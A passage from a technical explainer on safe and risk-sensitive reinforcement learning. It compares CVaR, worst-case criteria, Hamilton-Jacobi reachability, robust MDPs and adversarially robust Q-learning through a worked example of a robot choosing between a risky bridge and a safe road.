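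In the first navigation task, caution cut the average cost by about two-thirds and the reward by only about 4%. It reduced the reward much more in a simulation of a building's energy use, where the agent had to keep rooms comfortable during power cuts without drawing too much electricity from the grid. With q = 0.05, WCSAC and ORAC both met the limit, but their rewards were −1,418 and −1,299, compared with −606 for the ordinary agent, which exceeded it.

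McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC, like WCSAC, is meant to produce a safe policy after training and doesn't guarantee safety during it. CVaR can't account for a collapse the agent has never seen. If the agent's first 100 crossings all went well, a CVaR calculated from them would be 1.

### What if the collapse is much rarer?

The methods differ most in how they respond when a harm becomes less likely. The table shows when each agent takes the road, first with the usual collapse probability of 0.01 and then with one in a million. The other costs are unchanged.

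| Method | Takes the road at 0.01 | Takes the road at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Blend of average and worst case | β below 0.97 | β below 0.96 |
| Extra weight on bad surprises | κ above 0.61 | κ above 0.99995 |
| Exponential utility | λ above 0.0245 | λ above 0.136 |
| Cap on the worst cost | limit below 100 | limit below 100 |
| Cap on the probability of a collapse | ω below 0.01 | ω below 0.000001 |
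| CVaR | q below 25% | q below 0.0025% |

The blend and the cap on the worst cost are almost as insensitive to probability as Heger's rule, so the original objection still applies to them. The cap on probability, CVaR and the extra weight on bad surprises fully resolve that objection. If the collapse becomes 10,000 times rarer, the designer has to make the settings of these three about 10,000 times stricter to keep the agent off the bridge. For κ, the ratio between the weights on bad and good surprises has to change by that factor. Exponential utility is in between, because λ has to rise less than sixfold for the same change.

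But being sensitive to probability helps only if the agent can estimate the probability well, and it usually can't when a collapse happens once in a million crossings. The blend is useful in that case because a single collapse is enough to keep the agent on the road at almost any setting.

### When a catastrophe ends the future

An agent can become cautious without a special criterion. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) studies agents that maximise only expected discounted reward but can reach a catastrophe they cannot recover from.

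In Chen's model, the state is a number that measures the distance from the catastrophe, and the reward is the change in that number. In one example, a safe action always adds 1. A risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and subtracts 30 otherwise, for an average gain of 5.1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent usually takes the risky action. It takes the safe one when a loss of 30 would cause the catastrophe, because it would then also lose all its future gains.

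A version of the river example shows the same effect. Suppose each successful trip earns 10 before the cost of the route, so a trip by bridge earns 9 net and a trip by road earns 5. If the bridge collapses, the robot earns nothing and is destroyed. If γ is 0.9 from one trip to the next, always taking the bridge is worth about 82 and always taking the road is worth 50. If γ is 0.99, the bridge is worth about 448 and the road 500. An agent that minimises expected cost, or maximises expected reward, therefore takes the road if it gives the future enough weight, which here means a γ above about 0.987.

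This answers part of the objection to using expected value. In the original example, every trip was a separate task, so the agent had no reason to count the trips that a destroyed robot could no longer make. But this effect makes the agent cautious only about losing its own future rewards, so it adds no caution about a collapse that injures a passer-by and leaves the robot intact.

But Chen found that when even the safe action brings the agent closer to the catastrophe, the agent takes risks once the catastrophe is near. In one example, the safe action always subtracts 16, while the risky action adds 30 with probability 0.4 and subtracts 50 otherwise. The risky action is worse on average, but only a win can postpone the catastrophe. In all 69 settings of this kind that Chen tried, the agent chose the risky action in the states nearest the catastrophe.

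An agent using ordinary Q-learning found the same behaviour in both kinds of environment without knowing the probabilities. Chen's model has only one dimension, two actions and one kind of catastrophe, and Chen leaves more complex environments to future work.

In a task that consists only of costs, an agent can prefer a disaster that ends the task, because it also ends the costs. Suppose the robot must keep crossing the river forever, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, no rewards, and a cost of 100 if a collapse destroys it. Always taking the road has a total discounted cost of 500. A bridge that was certain to collapse on the first crossing would have a cost of only 100, so both Heger's agent and an agent that minimises average cost would choose the bridge. With the usual 1% chance of a collapse, the average-cost agent would take the road only if the designer set the cost of a collapse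 above 896, compared with 401 when each trip was a separate task.

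## How does the worst outcome differ from the worst moment on a path?

A robot that must cross the river forever can prefer a bridge that is certain to collapse, because the road's small costs eventually add up to more than the cost of one collapse. An agent that compared the highest single cost on each path would take the road however many trips lay ahead, because that cost is 5 for the road and 100 for the bridge.

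Heger's rule takes the maximum over possible random outcomes, but it still adds up the costs along each path. A peak criterion uses the highest single cost along a path instead of the total. Suppose one route has ten steps that cost 2 each and another has a single step that costs 9. Without discounting, the totals are 20 and 9, so Heger's agent takes the single step. The peaks are 2 and 9, so an agent that minimises the peak takes the ten small steps.

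The designer therefore has two separate choices to make, one about time and one about chance. The table adds the usual bridge.

| Route | Average total | Worst total | Average peak | Worst peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps of 2 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| One step of 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Bridge | 1.99 | 100 | 1.99 | 100 |

The single step has the lowest worst-case total cost, and the ten steps have the lowest worst-case peak cost. The bridge has both the lowest average total and the lowest average peak, so judging paths by their peak cost doesn't make an agent risk-averse.

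The total cost is a good measure of harm that accumulates, such as wear or a dose of radiation. When harm begins only at a certain limit, the highest cost is a better measure. For example, a motor can run warm all day, but a minute of extreme heat may ruin it. However, if a cost of 9 is unavoidable, an agent that considers only the highest cost has no reason to avoid further costs of 8, no matter how many there are.

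### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Control engineers have a well-developed theory of peaks called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* that engineers can use it to find every state from which a system may end in failure even with the best possible control. The remaining states form the safe set.

The designer starts with a function h(s) that is positive in failure states and zero or negative elsewhere. Suppose a robot is rolling towards the river, and h is its distance past the water's edge in metres, so h = −4 means it is still 4 metres away. Each second it moves forward by its speed and can then reduce that speed by 1 metre per second. At 1 metre per second it needs 1 metre to stop, at 2 it needs 3, and at 3 it needs 6.

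Four metres from the water, h is −4 at all three speeds. The reachability value, V, is the highest h the robot will reach if it brakes as hard as it can. V is −3, −1 or +2, depending on the speed. At a speed of 3, V is +2, so the robot is certain to end up in the river even though it is still dry.

The traditional method calculates V on a grid covering every combination of position, speed and other variables. With 100 points for each of six variables, the grid has a trillion cells. Ganai and colleagues report that engineers have used such grids in practice for systems with at most six variables, which is why people turned to reinforcement learning.

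### Why the plain recursion is hard to learn

In a world without chance, the reachability value satisfies:

V(s) = max( h(s), min over a of V(s′) )

The highest h from now on is the larger of the current h and the lowest peak the agent can achieve from the next state. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the same equation with the maximum and minimum swapped, because it uses safety margins, which are negative in failure states.

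Like Heger's equation without discounting, this equation does not shrink errors. Suppose the robot has stopped 1 metre from the water and will stay there. The value should be −1, but the equation only requires V = max(−1, V), which any number from −1 upwards satisfies. An agent that starts with an estimate of +50 will still have +50 no matter how many times it repeats the calculation.

A table can avoid this if its entries start low, as Heger's did. If every entry starts at h(s), the first round gives the lowest peak over one step, the second over two, and so on. The entries rise to the right values, in finitely many rounds if there are finitely many states. A neural network can still overestimate, and the error can then sustain itself, as under Heger's rule.

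Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max( h(s), min over a of V(s′) )

*λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies reachability to humanoid robots, explains that γ can stand for the probability that an episode continues. If γ is 0.9, the episode ends now with probability 0.1, and in that case the agent's score is the present h. Otherwise the recursion continues as before. As in Heger's discounted equation, each round now cuts the largest error to at most γ times its size. This property, called a contraction, guarantees that there is only one solution and that the agent can learn it from any starting estimate.

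The table follows the robot that is 4 metres from the water at a speed of 3, with γ = 0.9 and all estimates starting at 0. The robot brakes throughout because no other action gives a better result.

| State | h | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 3 | −4 | −0.40 | −0.49 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| Speed 2 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Speed 1 | +1 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
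| Stopped | +2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In round 3, for example, the top entry is 0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.32. The river affects the estimate one state further back each round, and after four rounds the estimates stop changing. The undiscounted value is 2 in all four states. The discounted values are lower but still positive, which correctly indicates that the robot can't avoid the water.

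The method made it possible to solve much larger problems. Ganai and colleagues list it as model-free, meaning that the agent learns without equations for how the system moves. They report published results for it on systems of up to 18 dimensions, and they also list a 2022 method by Yu and colleagues that handles 112 dimensions using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. However, both methods worked in settings without random disturbances, so those results are little evidence of how they would handle a bridge that collapses by chance.

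### What discounting does to the safe set

Suppose the robot is 20 metres from the water and moving towards it at a speed of 6. It needs 21 metres to stop, so it will end up 1 metre into the river even if it brakes at once. With γ = 0.9, this state has a discounted value of −3.95, which would put it well inside the safe set.

The equation gives this answer because it mixes the present h into the value at every step. The robot spends several seconds far from the water, and the safe readings from that time outweigh a small overshoot at the end. The value turns positive only when the robot is 5 metres away at a speed of 3, long after any action could have stopped it in time.

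If the agent calculates the discounted values exactly, they can't exceed the true peak, because at each step the equation averages h(s) with a figure no higher than that peak. The agent therefore never marks a safe state as unsafe, but it may underestimate the peak and mark an unsafe state as safe, which is the worse mistake.

Raising γ reduces the problem. With γ = 0.99, the value 20 metres from the water becomes +0.45, correctly positive. *λ-Reachability* notes that the solution approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1. But a higher γ also makes errors shrink more slowly. An error is guaranteed to fall to a tenth of its size within 22 rounds when γ is 0.9, 230 rounds when it is 0.99 and 2,302 when it is 0.999. No single γ below 1 works for every system, because a system with a longer stopping time needs a higher γ.

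*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises Fisac and colleagues for inserting the discount "ad hoc", and uses a cost that accumulates over time instead of a peak. A total cost can also identify the safe set, as Heger's does when only harm has a cost. The earlier *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, by Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, also made the calculation a contraction, but its formulation only approximates the reachable set.

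### An operator that keeps the sign

In July 2026 El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, proposed a recursion that they say preserves the safe set exactly. They took the value function from earlier work by Choi and colleagues and supplied the recursion that an agent needs to learn it. They mainly discuss how to reach a target, but say that avoiding one works analogously. In discrete steps, and with signs chosen so that failure is positive, their idea becomes:

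V(s) = max( h(s), γ · min over a of V(s′) )

Here the discount only multiplies the future value, without mixing in the present h. A reading of +1 that lies six steps ahead becomes 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, and discounting can't make it negative. The robot 20 metres from the water therefore has a value of about 0.53, so the agent can identify its state as unsafe. The recursion is also a contraction.

The claim is correct, but it depends on counting a value of exactly 0 as safe. Discounting shrinks negative readings towards zero too. If the robot stays 1 metre from the water forever, its discounted readings are −1, −0.9, −0.81 and so on, and the smallest number that none of them exceeds is 0. So over an infinite future every safe state has a value of exactly 0, and every unsafe state has a value above 0. El-Hajj and colleagues define their reachable set with "at most zero" at one point and "less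 than zero" later. Over an infinite future only "less than zero" works, because "at most zero" would count every state as reachable.

This makes the safe set harder to learn than the proof suggests. A state that is 50 steps from an unavoidable overshoot of 1 metre has a value of about 0.005, while a safe state has a value of 0. A neural network with errors of 0.01 can't reliably distinguish the two. The new recursion also doesn't record how safe a state is, since stopping 1 metre from the water and stopping 100 metres from it both give 0. In Fisac and colleagues' version, those values would be −1 and −100. Over a limited number of steps the problem is less severe, because negative values don't shrink all the way to zero.

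El-Hajj and colleagues tested the recursion on two simple systems. A point mass had to reach a target by accelerating and braking, and a Dubins car, which moves at constant speed and can only steer, had to avoid a circular region. They trained small neural networks and compared them with conventional numerical solutions. The learned values for the point mass closely matched the reference solution, but the point mass can reach the target from anywhere, so there was no boundary to check. For the car, the learned boundary of the unsafe region closely matched the undiscounted boundary. They show this in a plot and don't count how many states ended up on the wrong side.

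They also calculated the training targets from exact equations of motion, so the agent wasn't learning about an unknown world. They acknowledge that this is closer to approximate dynamic programming than to ordinary reinforcement learning. They have no proof that training a network on the recursion converges, and they leave disturbances and random dynamics to future work.

### Why averaging over chance loses the guarantee

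So far each action has had only one possible next state. If there are several, the agent must combine their values, and the usual learning methods average them. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) also averages them in the safety part of its method.

Suppose h is −1 on either bank of the river and +10 in the water. The bridge leads to the far bank with probability 0.99 and to the water with probability 0.01. The average h of the next state is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 10 = −0.89, which is negative, so the agent counts the bridge as safe. For the agent to count it as unsafe, the designer would have to raise h in the water above 99. That threshold depends on how rare the collapse is, as it did for penalties under expected cost.

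The recursion can give a value below the average peak because it averages over next steps before taking the maximum. Suppose h is 5 now and will next be 0 or 9 with equal probability, and then the episode ends. Without discounting, the recursion gives max(5, 4.5) = 5. But the peak is 5 half the time and 9 half the time, so the average peak is 7.

To keep a worst-case guarantee, the agent has to take both maxima:

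V(s) = max( h(s), min over a of max over possible s′ of V(s′) )

The bridge then has a value of +10. This calculation takes Heger's maximum over chance outcomes inside the reachability maximum over time. Like Heger's rule, it ignores probabilities.

Another solution is to keep the average but set every negative h to 0, so that safe outcomes can't cancel harmful ones. The average for the bridge becomes 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which is positive, so the bridge counts as unsafe. The same change would also fix Fisac and colleagues' discounted equation, because negative values could no longer outweigh a later failure. But the agent again loses its record of how safe a state is, and a one-in-a-million collapse has a value of only 0.00001, which a network could easily miss. Barrier learning avoids such small values by marking actions as either safe or unsafe.

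*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the opposite event, arriving safely at a known safe base. Its value is the average reward for the agent's first safe arrival, where the reward shrinks with every step of delay. Discounting doesn't change which states have some chance of success, but it makes the value depend on both the chance of arriving and the delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a certain arrival after ten steps has a value of about 0.35, the same as a 35% chance of arriving at once. A positive value therefore shows only that success is possible.

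### How an agent can earn rewards and stay in the safe set

An agent trained only to minimize its peak cost can often keep that cost low by standing still. To make the agent useful, the designer has to combine the safety value with a measure of how well the agent does its job.

The simplest way is a safety filter. The agent follows a task policy unless the safety value shows that the next action would leave the safe set, in which case it takes the safest action instead. The filter works with any task policy, but Rao and colleagues point out that it can produce jerky behaviour. If the task policy doesn't account for the river, it keeps steering the robot towards the water and the filter keeps turning it away.

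Another approach is to limit the peak during training. Most methods for learning under constraints limit a total, but a peak can be written as a total. The agent remembers its highest cost so far and counts only the amount by which a new cost exceeds it. For costs of 2, 5, 3 and 9, it counts 2, 3, 0 and 4, which add up to 9, the highest cost. Zhao and colleagues used this idea in 2023 in a method called state-wise constrained policy optimisation. The agent's state must include the highest cost so far, because the amount counted depends on it. This doesn't solve the problem of chance, however. If the limit applies to the average peak, a limit of 5 still allows the bridge, whose average peak is 1.99.

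Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, use a reachability value as the cost. A driver who swerves hard enough to miss an obstacle may lose control of the car, so their h combines the distance to the obstacle with a measure of the car's stability. It is a smooth maximum of the two, so either danger can make h positive. The agent first learns the reachability value from recorded data on extreme driving, then learns to drive using that value as a safety cost. In simulations and tests with a real vehicle on slippery surfaces, they report that the agent reached its goal more often and kept larger safety margins than the comparison methods.

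This approach gives the agent a signal of danger before a collision, unlike a cost for collisions alone. But training adjusts the weight on safety until the average cost is acceptable, so it doesn't guarantee that every drive stays inside the safe set.

Feasibility-guided methods also learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Rao and colleagues describe several, including a 2024 method by Zheng and colleagues, that use reachability to estimate the largest region in which the agent can remain safe. A generative model, such as a diffusion model, then proposes actions that serve the task and keep the agent inside this region. Generating each action can take many rounds of computation, which is a problem for a robot that has to react quickly. A designer can train a faster policy to imitate the slow one, but Rao and colleagues say that this weakens the safety guarantee. The estimated region also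 depends on what the recorded data contain.

In some tasks, only the highest reward along a path matters, just as only the highest cost does. Sharpless et al., in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, study an agent that must reach a reward threshold at some point without ever crossing a penalty threshold. They prove that this problem splits into reachability problems that already have solutions, and report that their method beat several others in success, safety and speed.

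### One value for reward and safety

Rao and colleagues put both objectives into a single table of values. They write it in rewards and safety margins. With the signs changed to costs, and without the opponent that they add to represent disturbances, the equation is:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · max( c, h(s) ) + γ · max( c + average over s′ of min_b Q(s′, b), S(s, a) )

S(s, a) is the discounted safety value of the agent's current policy. When γ is close to 1, the first term hardly matters. An action's value is then roughly the higher of its total cost and its safety value, so a large reward can't make up for a dangerous path.

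Suppose a shortcut earns 100, which counts as a cost of −100, but has a safety value of +1. Its combined value is about 1. A safe route earns 20 and has a safety value of −50, so its combined value is about −20. The agent takes the safe route because its combined value is lower.

This works only if the safety values of safe routes are far enough below zero. If the safe route's safety value were −5, its combined value would also be −5. A second safe route that earned only 10 but had a safety value of −8 would get a combined value of −8, and the agent would choose it although it earns half as much. Rao and colleagues solve this by multiplying h by a large constant K. With K = 10, the safety values become −50 and −80, the combined values become −20 and −10, and the agent picks the first route.

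They give a value of K that is always large enough:

K = (2 − γ) · R / ( (1 − γ) · δ )

R is the highest possible reward per step, and δ is the smallest margin any safe policy keeps. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.1, K has to be 1,010. If safe policies can come arbitrarily close to the boundary, no finite K is certain to be enough, but under a further condition the loss of reward disappears as K grows. Very large values can make training unstable, so in practice the researchers set K as high as they can by trial and error.

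The agent's learning is also circular, because the safety values depend on its policy, the policy depends on the combined values, and the combined values depend on the safety values. A tiny change in one entry can switch the policy and abruptly change the safety values. The agent therefore updates the safety values faster than the combined values, so that the safety values nearly match the current policy before it changes again.

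For finite tables, Rao and colleagues prove that this process converges to a policy that always stays safe and earns as much as any safe policy can. The proof makes the strong assumptions that the table is already close to one that gives a safe policy, and that every action with any chance of leaving the safe region has a clearly unsafe safety value. But safety values are averages over the next states, so an action that rarely causes an accident can count as safe, as the bridge did with a value of −0.89, and the proof does not cover such actions.

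They tested a neural-network version, JointSAC, on 11 simulated robot tasks while a trained opponent disturbed the robot. They compared it with a safety filter and three methods that limit average cost: PCPO, PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag. The table gives the average reward and then the average cost per episode for five of the tasks, with v0 and v1 marking versions of the same task. Each number comes from five training runs with 300 test episodes each.

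| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PCPO | PPO-Lag | SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0.00 | 1,374 / 0.00 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 |
| Walker | 2,870 / 0.00 | 973 / 0.00 | 850 / 0.01 | 3,963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 |
| Ant, velocity task v1 | 941 / 0.00 | 633 / 0.00 | −2,916 / 0.38 | 63 / 1.03 | 582 / 0.97 |
| Half-cheetah, velocity task v0 | 1,783 / 0.00 | 986 / 0.01 | 453 / 0.01 | 2,214 / 152.87 | 2,256 / 0.15 |
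| Walker, velocity task v0 | 1,842 / 0.01 | 547 / 0.35 | 640 / 0.22 | 1,583 / 1.56 | 462 / 0.76 |

JointSAC had the highest reward in six of the 11 tasks. In four of the others, every agent with a higher reward also had a higher cost. In the remaining task, balancing a pendulum, the safety filter and SAC-Lag scored a perfect 1,000 with zero cost, and JointSAC scored 999. The spread between runs implies that nearly all of PPO-Lag's cost of 152.87 came from one of its five runs.

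The safety filter is the most informative comparison because it was also very safe. In seven tasks, both it and JointSAC had an average cost of 0.00. The filter was slightly safer on the hopper and clearly less safe on the two walker velocity tasks. The main difference was in reward. JointSAC earned more in every task except the pendulum, and more than three times as much in both walker velocity tasks.

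These are average costs, so they don't show how many episodes contained a violation. JointSAC's worst result, 0.03 on the hopper, is a total cost of about 45 over 1,500 episodes. Even an average that rounds to 0.00 could mean a total of up to 7. Rao and colleagues call the violations "near-zero" and acknowledge that the strict guarantee no longer holds when a neural network replaces the table. Their method also needs a continuous measure of safety and a full view of the state. A robot at the river might measure its distance from the water, but it would also need an equally good measure of how close the bridge is to collapsing.

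## What if the worst case comes from a wrong model or an opponent?

An engineer who inspects the bridge can usually give only an upper limit on the chance of collapse, such as 3% or 5% per crossing, rather than an exact figure such as 1%. Heger's agent can't use this limit, because any chance above zero gives the bridge a worst cost of 100. An agent that minimises average cost needs a single figure, and may take the wrong route if that figure is wrong.

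In a robust Markov decision process, the agent can use the whole range. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published the basic theory in 2005. The designer supplies an ambiguity set, which is the collection of transition probabilities that the agent treats as possible. The agent then minimises its expected cost under the worst member of that set:

Q(s, a) = max over p in P(s, a) of the average under p of [c + γ · min_b Q(s′, b)]

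Here P(s, a) is the ambiguity set for action a in state s. If the bridge collapses with probability p, its average cost is 1 + 99p. When p can be as high as 0.03, the worst average cost is 3.97 and the agent takes the bridge. Raising the limit to 0.05 makes the worst average 5.95, so the agent takes the road. The choice changes when the limit is about 0.04.

Ordinary expected cost and Heger's criterion are the two extremes. If the set contains only one distribution, the equation is the ordinary one for expected cost. If it contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, one of them makes the collapse certain, so the worst average is 100. Heger's criterion therefore suits an agent that knows what can happen but not how often.

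A set between these extremes also reduces the effect of the landslide that sent Heger's agent back to the bridge. Even if the designer allows for ten landslides in a million trips, the road's worst average rises only from 5 to about 5.001.

### What belongs in the set?

Designers often start from a best guess, called the nominal model, and add every distribution that is close enough to it. Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, study three common ways to do this. The simplest is a contamination set, in which the nominal model holds with probability 1 − δ and anything may happen with probability δ.

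Suppose "anything" means any outcome the chosen route can have. The bridge's value is then (1 − δ) · 1.99 + δ · 100, and the agent takes the road once δ exceeds about 0.03. Malfaz and Salichs used this same blend of average and worst case, so with a contamination set, their daring factor can be read as the probability that the nominal model is right.

But the usual contamination set allows a jump to any state in the process. The road could then end in a collapse too, and its value would be (1 − δ) · 5 + δ · 100. That is higher than the bridge's value for every δ below 1, so the agent always takes the bridge, because the added risk is the same on both routes and can't change the choice between them.

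A total variation set limits how much probability can move from one outcome to another, and it has the same weakness. A Wasserstein set also counts how far the probability moves. Suppose the designer puts a safe bridge crossing at distance 1 from a collapse and a road trip at distance 10, and allows probability times distance to reach 0.04. The probability of a collapse can then rise by 0.04 for the bridge, giving a worst average of 5.95, but by only 0.004 for the road, giving 5.38. The agent takes the road, but only because the designer already treated it as safer when setting the distances.

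Most of the theory also assumes that the set is rectangular, which means that the worst distribution for one state and action doesn't depend on the worst distribution for any other. Xu and colleagues explain that this keeps step-by-step calculation possible but rules out linked errors. Suppose the agent must make two crossings, each with its own bridge and road. One bridge collapses 5% of the time and the other 1%, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Taking both bridges costs 5.95 + 1.99 = 7.94 on average, less than the 10 for taking both roads. With a rectangular set, both bridges collapse 5% of the time in the worst case, which raises the average cost to 11.9, so the agent takes the roads.

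### How can samples reveal a worst case that never occurs in them?

If the simulated bridge collapses on 1% of crossings, the costs an agent sees will average 1.99, however long it practises. To calculate 5.95, it has to combine those samples with the ambiguity set.

The robust Q-learning method in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) does this for a set formed by adding a known collection of deviations to the simulator's unknown probabilities. Suppose the bridge's true collapse probability may be up to 0.04 higher than the simulator's. The extra collapses would raise the average cost by up to 0.04 × 99 = 3.96, so the agent adds 3.96 to the cost of every simulated crossing. Its entry for the bridge then settles at 1.99 + 3.96 = 5.95. The update doesn't require the simulator's collapse probability, 0.01, as an input.

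*Robust Q-Learning for Finite Ambiguity Sets* (Decker and Sester, 2024) lets the designer specify any finite list of candidate distributions, which need not be close to one another. With the paper's rewards converted to costs, the agent at each step uses its current table to calculate the average one-step estimate for its next action under every candidate. It picks the candidate with the highest average, draws the next state from that candidate, and makes an ordinary Q-learning update. If the candidate collapse probabilities for the bridge are 0.01 and 0.05, the agent always draws from 0.05, so one simulated crossing in 20 ends in a collapse and the table entry for crossing settles at 5.95.

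Decker and Sester prove that the table converges to the correct robust values with probability 1 if the discount factor is below 1 and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold. The list can be as varied as the designer likes, but computing time grows in proportion to its length. The method also requires a lot of knowledge, because the agent must be able to calculate an exact average under every candidate. Once it has done so, it could use that average as its one-step estimate instead of drawing a random state.

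Unlike Heger's entries, robust entries can fall, so they can start at any value. Suppose the agent uses a learning rate of 1/n and gets a false reading of 1,000 on its 100th trip by road. The road's entry jumps to about 15, but roughly 950 more normal trips bring it back below 5.95. A robust agent can also respond if the simulator's bridge is repaired and stops collapsing. The bridge's average is then 1, and adding the same 3.96 gives 4.96, just low enough for the agent to cross it again. With a fixed list of candidates, however, the bridge's entry stays near 5.95 until the designer changes the list.

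### Robust learning without discounting

Discounting made Heger's agent cross a bridge whose damage arrived 31 steps later. Xu and colleagues avoid this by judging a policy by its average reward per step over an unlimited time, so that late damage counts in full. Without γ, each round of the calculation is no longer guaranteed to shrink the errors. They prove that it still shrinks the differences between errors, though it may not shrink a constant error shared by every entry. Such a constant doesn't affect which action looks best, and the agent removes it after each round by subtracting the entry for one fixed state and action.

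The agent learns only from the nominal simulator. For a contamination set, it mixes the value of each sampled next state with the worst value in the table, using weights of 1 − δ and δ. For the other two kinds of set, the worst case doesn't depend on the probabilities in such a simple way, so the agent combines sample batches of varying size. The number of samples needed to bring the typical error below ε grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

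This guarantee holds only if the set isn't too wide, the agent can sample every action in every state, and the nominal process can get from any state to any other under every fixed policy. That last assumption excludes many of the dangers this kind of agent is supposed to avoid. It fails if a collapse destroys the robot for good, because the robot can't return to any other state. It also fails if the robot can recover, because an agent that always takes the road never reaches the collapsed state.

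They tested the Q-learning method in a ride-hailing simulation with five zones and two driving modes. The error shrank under all three kinds of set, which supports the theory. But they computed the reference values with a coarse search. Also, every zone could be reached from every other, so the test had no disaster to avoid.

### What if something else chooses the action?

So far the agent has always carried out the action it chose, but a robot may slip, have a motor fault or fall under an attacker's control. *SQT* (2024) introduces Heger's rule with the example of an adversary who may take over in the next state. However, Heger's agent assumes that it will stay in control and prepares only for bad luck.

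In 2003 Chris Gaskett proposed β-pessimistic Q-learning, which values the next state by a mix of its best and worst actions. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, describe their method Q(κ) as comparable, and interpret the weight on the worst action as the probability of losing control. If η is that probability, the update in costs is:

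Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [c + γ · ((1 − η) · min_b Q(s′, b) + η · max_b Q(s′, b))]

Gaskett's β replaces η. When β is 0, the rule is Q-learning, and when it is 1, the agent assumes that it will make the worst choice at every later step. Q(κ) is a case of a more general method in which the designer can list several possible controllers, such as a motor that moves at random, and give each a probability.

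Suppose a path runs along the riverbank, and at one point a wrong step would put the robot in the water at a cost of 100. The path costs 1 and a detour inland costs 5. A Q-learning agent takes the path, because it would never choose the wrong step. An agent with η = 0.1 and no discounting values the path at 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11, so it goes inland. It would go inland for any η above 0.04.

The same rule does not make the agent more cautious about the bridge, because the entries are still averages over chance. The bridge has a value of 1.99 and the road has a value of 5, so the agent prepares for being forced to take the road, which it treats as the "worst" action.

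Klima and colleagues prove that Q(κ) converges for any fixed η, using Littman and Szepesvári's result that a weighted mix of a minimum and a maximum is a non-expansion. If η shrinks to zero during learning, the agent learns the ordinary Q-learning values. They emphasise that the agent can learn a robust policy without experiencing an attack. It must still learn that the water is dangerous, and in their tests it did so by falling in while exploring.

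In one of those tests, a robot crossed a grid containing puddles. Two agents controlled it, one moving it up and down and the other left and right. Each move cost 1, and stepping in a puddle cost 100 and sent the robot back to the start. With η = 0, the agents learned a path of six moves. With η = 0.01, they learned another six-move path that stayed further from the puddles, and with η = 0.1, they learned an even safer path of eight moves.

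After 100,000 training episodes without attacks, the researchers let an attacker take over at each step with a probability between 0.001 and 0.2, and set η to that probability. Q(κ) had the best average result in the puddle grid over the whole range. In a simpler grid beside a cliff, it did about as well as SARSA and Expected SARSA, two standard methods that learn the value of what the agent does, including its random exploration. Klima and colleagues explain that the cliff grid offers few safe paths. Expected SARSA is also somewhat cautious already, because its value estimates account for some wrong moves when the agent explores 10% of the time.

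The attacker in these tests chose the worst action according to the agent's own table, which is what the training rule assumes. The tests also used no discounting, while the convergence proof relies on a discount factor below 1.

### An opponent that pushes the robot

The worst case can come from an opponent whose strength is limited. In *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming* (2002), Morimoto and Atkeson designed a walking controller for a simulated two-legged robot by imagining an opponent that pushes on its joints. The controller minimises a cost for energy use and poor walking, while the opponent tries to maximise that cost but is penalised for large pushes. The penalty has the same role as the ambiguity set, since lowering it allows a stronger opponent and makes the controller more cautious.

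They then added joint friction that none of the controllers had been designed for. At the stronger of two friction levels, a hand-tuned controller fell after 49 steps and a controller optimised without an opponent fell after 24. The one designed against an opponent was still walking when the trial ended at 1,000 steps. In undisturbed walking, its control cost was only 9% higher than the other optimised controller's (3.86 compared with 3.54). The opponent was therefore useful even though it didn't resemble the actual problem, which was a steady drag rather than a deliberate attack.

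### False sensor readings

An attacker can also change what the robot sees without interfering with the robot itself. Suppose the robot on the riverbank chooses its steps from a distance reading, and the attacker can shift that reading by up to half a metre. The attacker can then make the robot take any action its policy would choose at a distance within half a metre of the true one.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, build this into a method for constrained tasks, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. They train a critic to predict the worst expected cost an attacker could cause:

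Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [c + γ · max over b in Ω(s′) of Q(s′, b)]

Ω(s′) contains the actions the policy might take in state s′ if the attacker shifted its reading of the state by the permitted amount. This is like Q(κ) with η = 1, except that the attacker can choose only from Ω. The printed formula for training the critic has a min in place of the max, which looks like a slip because a min would make the critic assume the least harmful attack.

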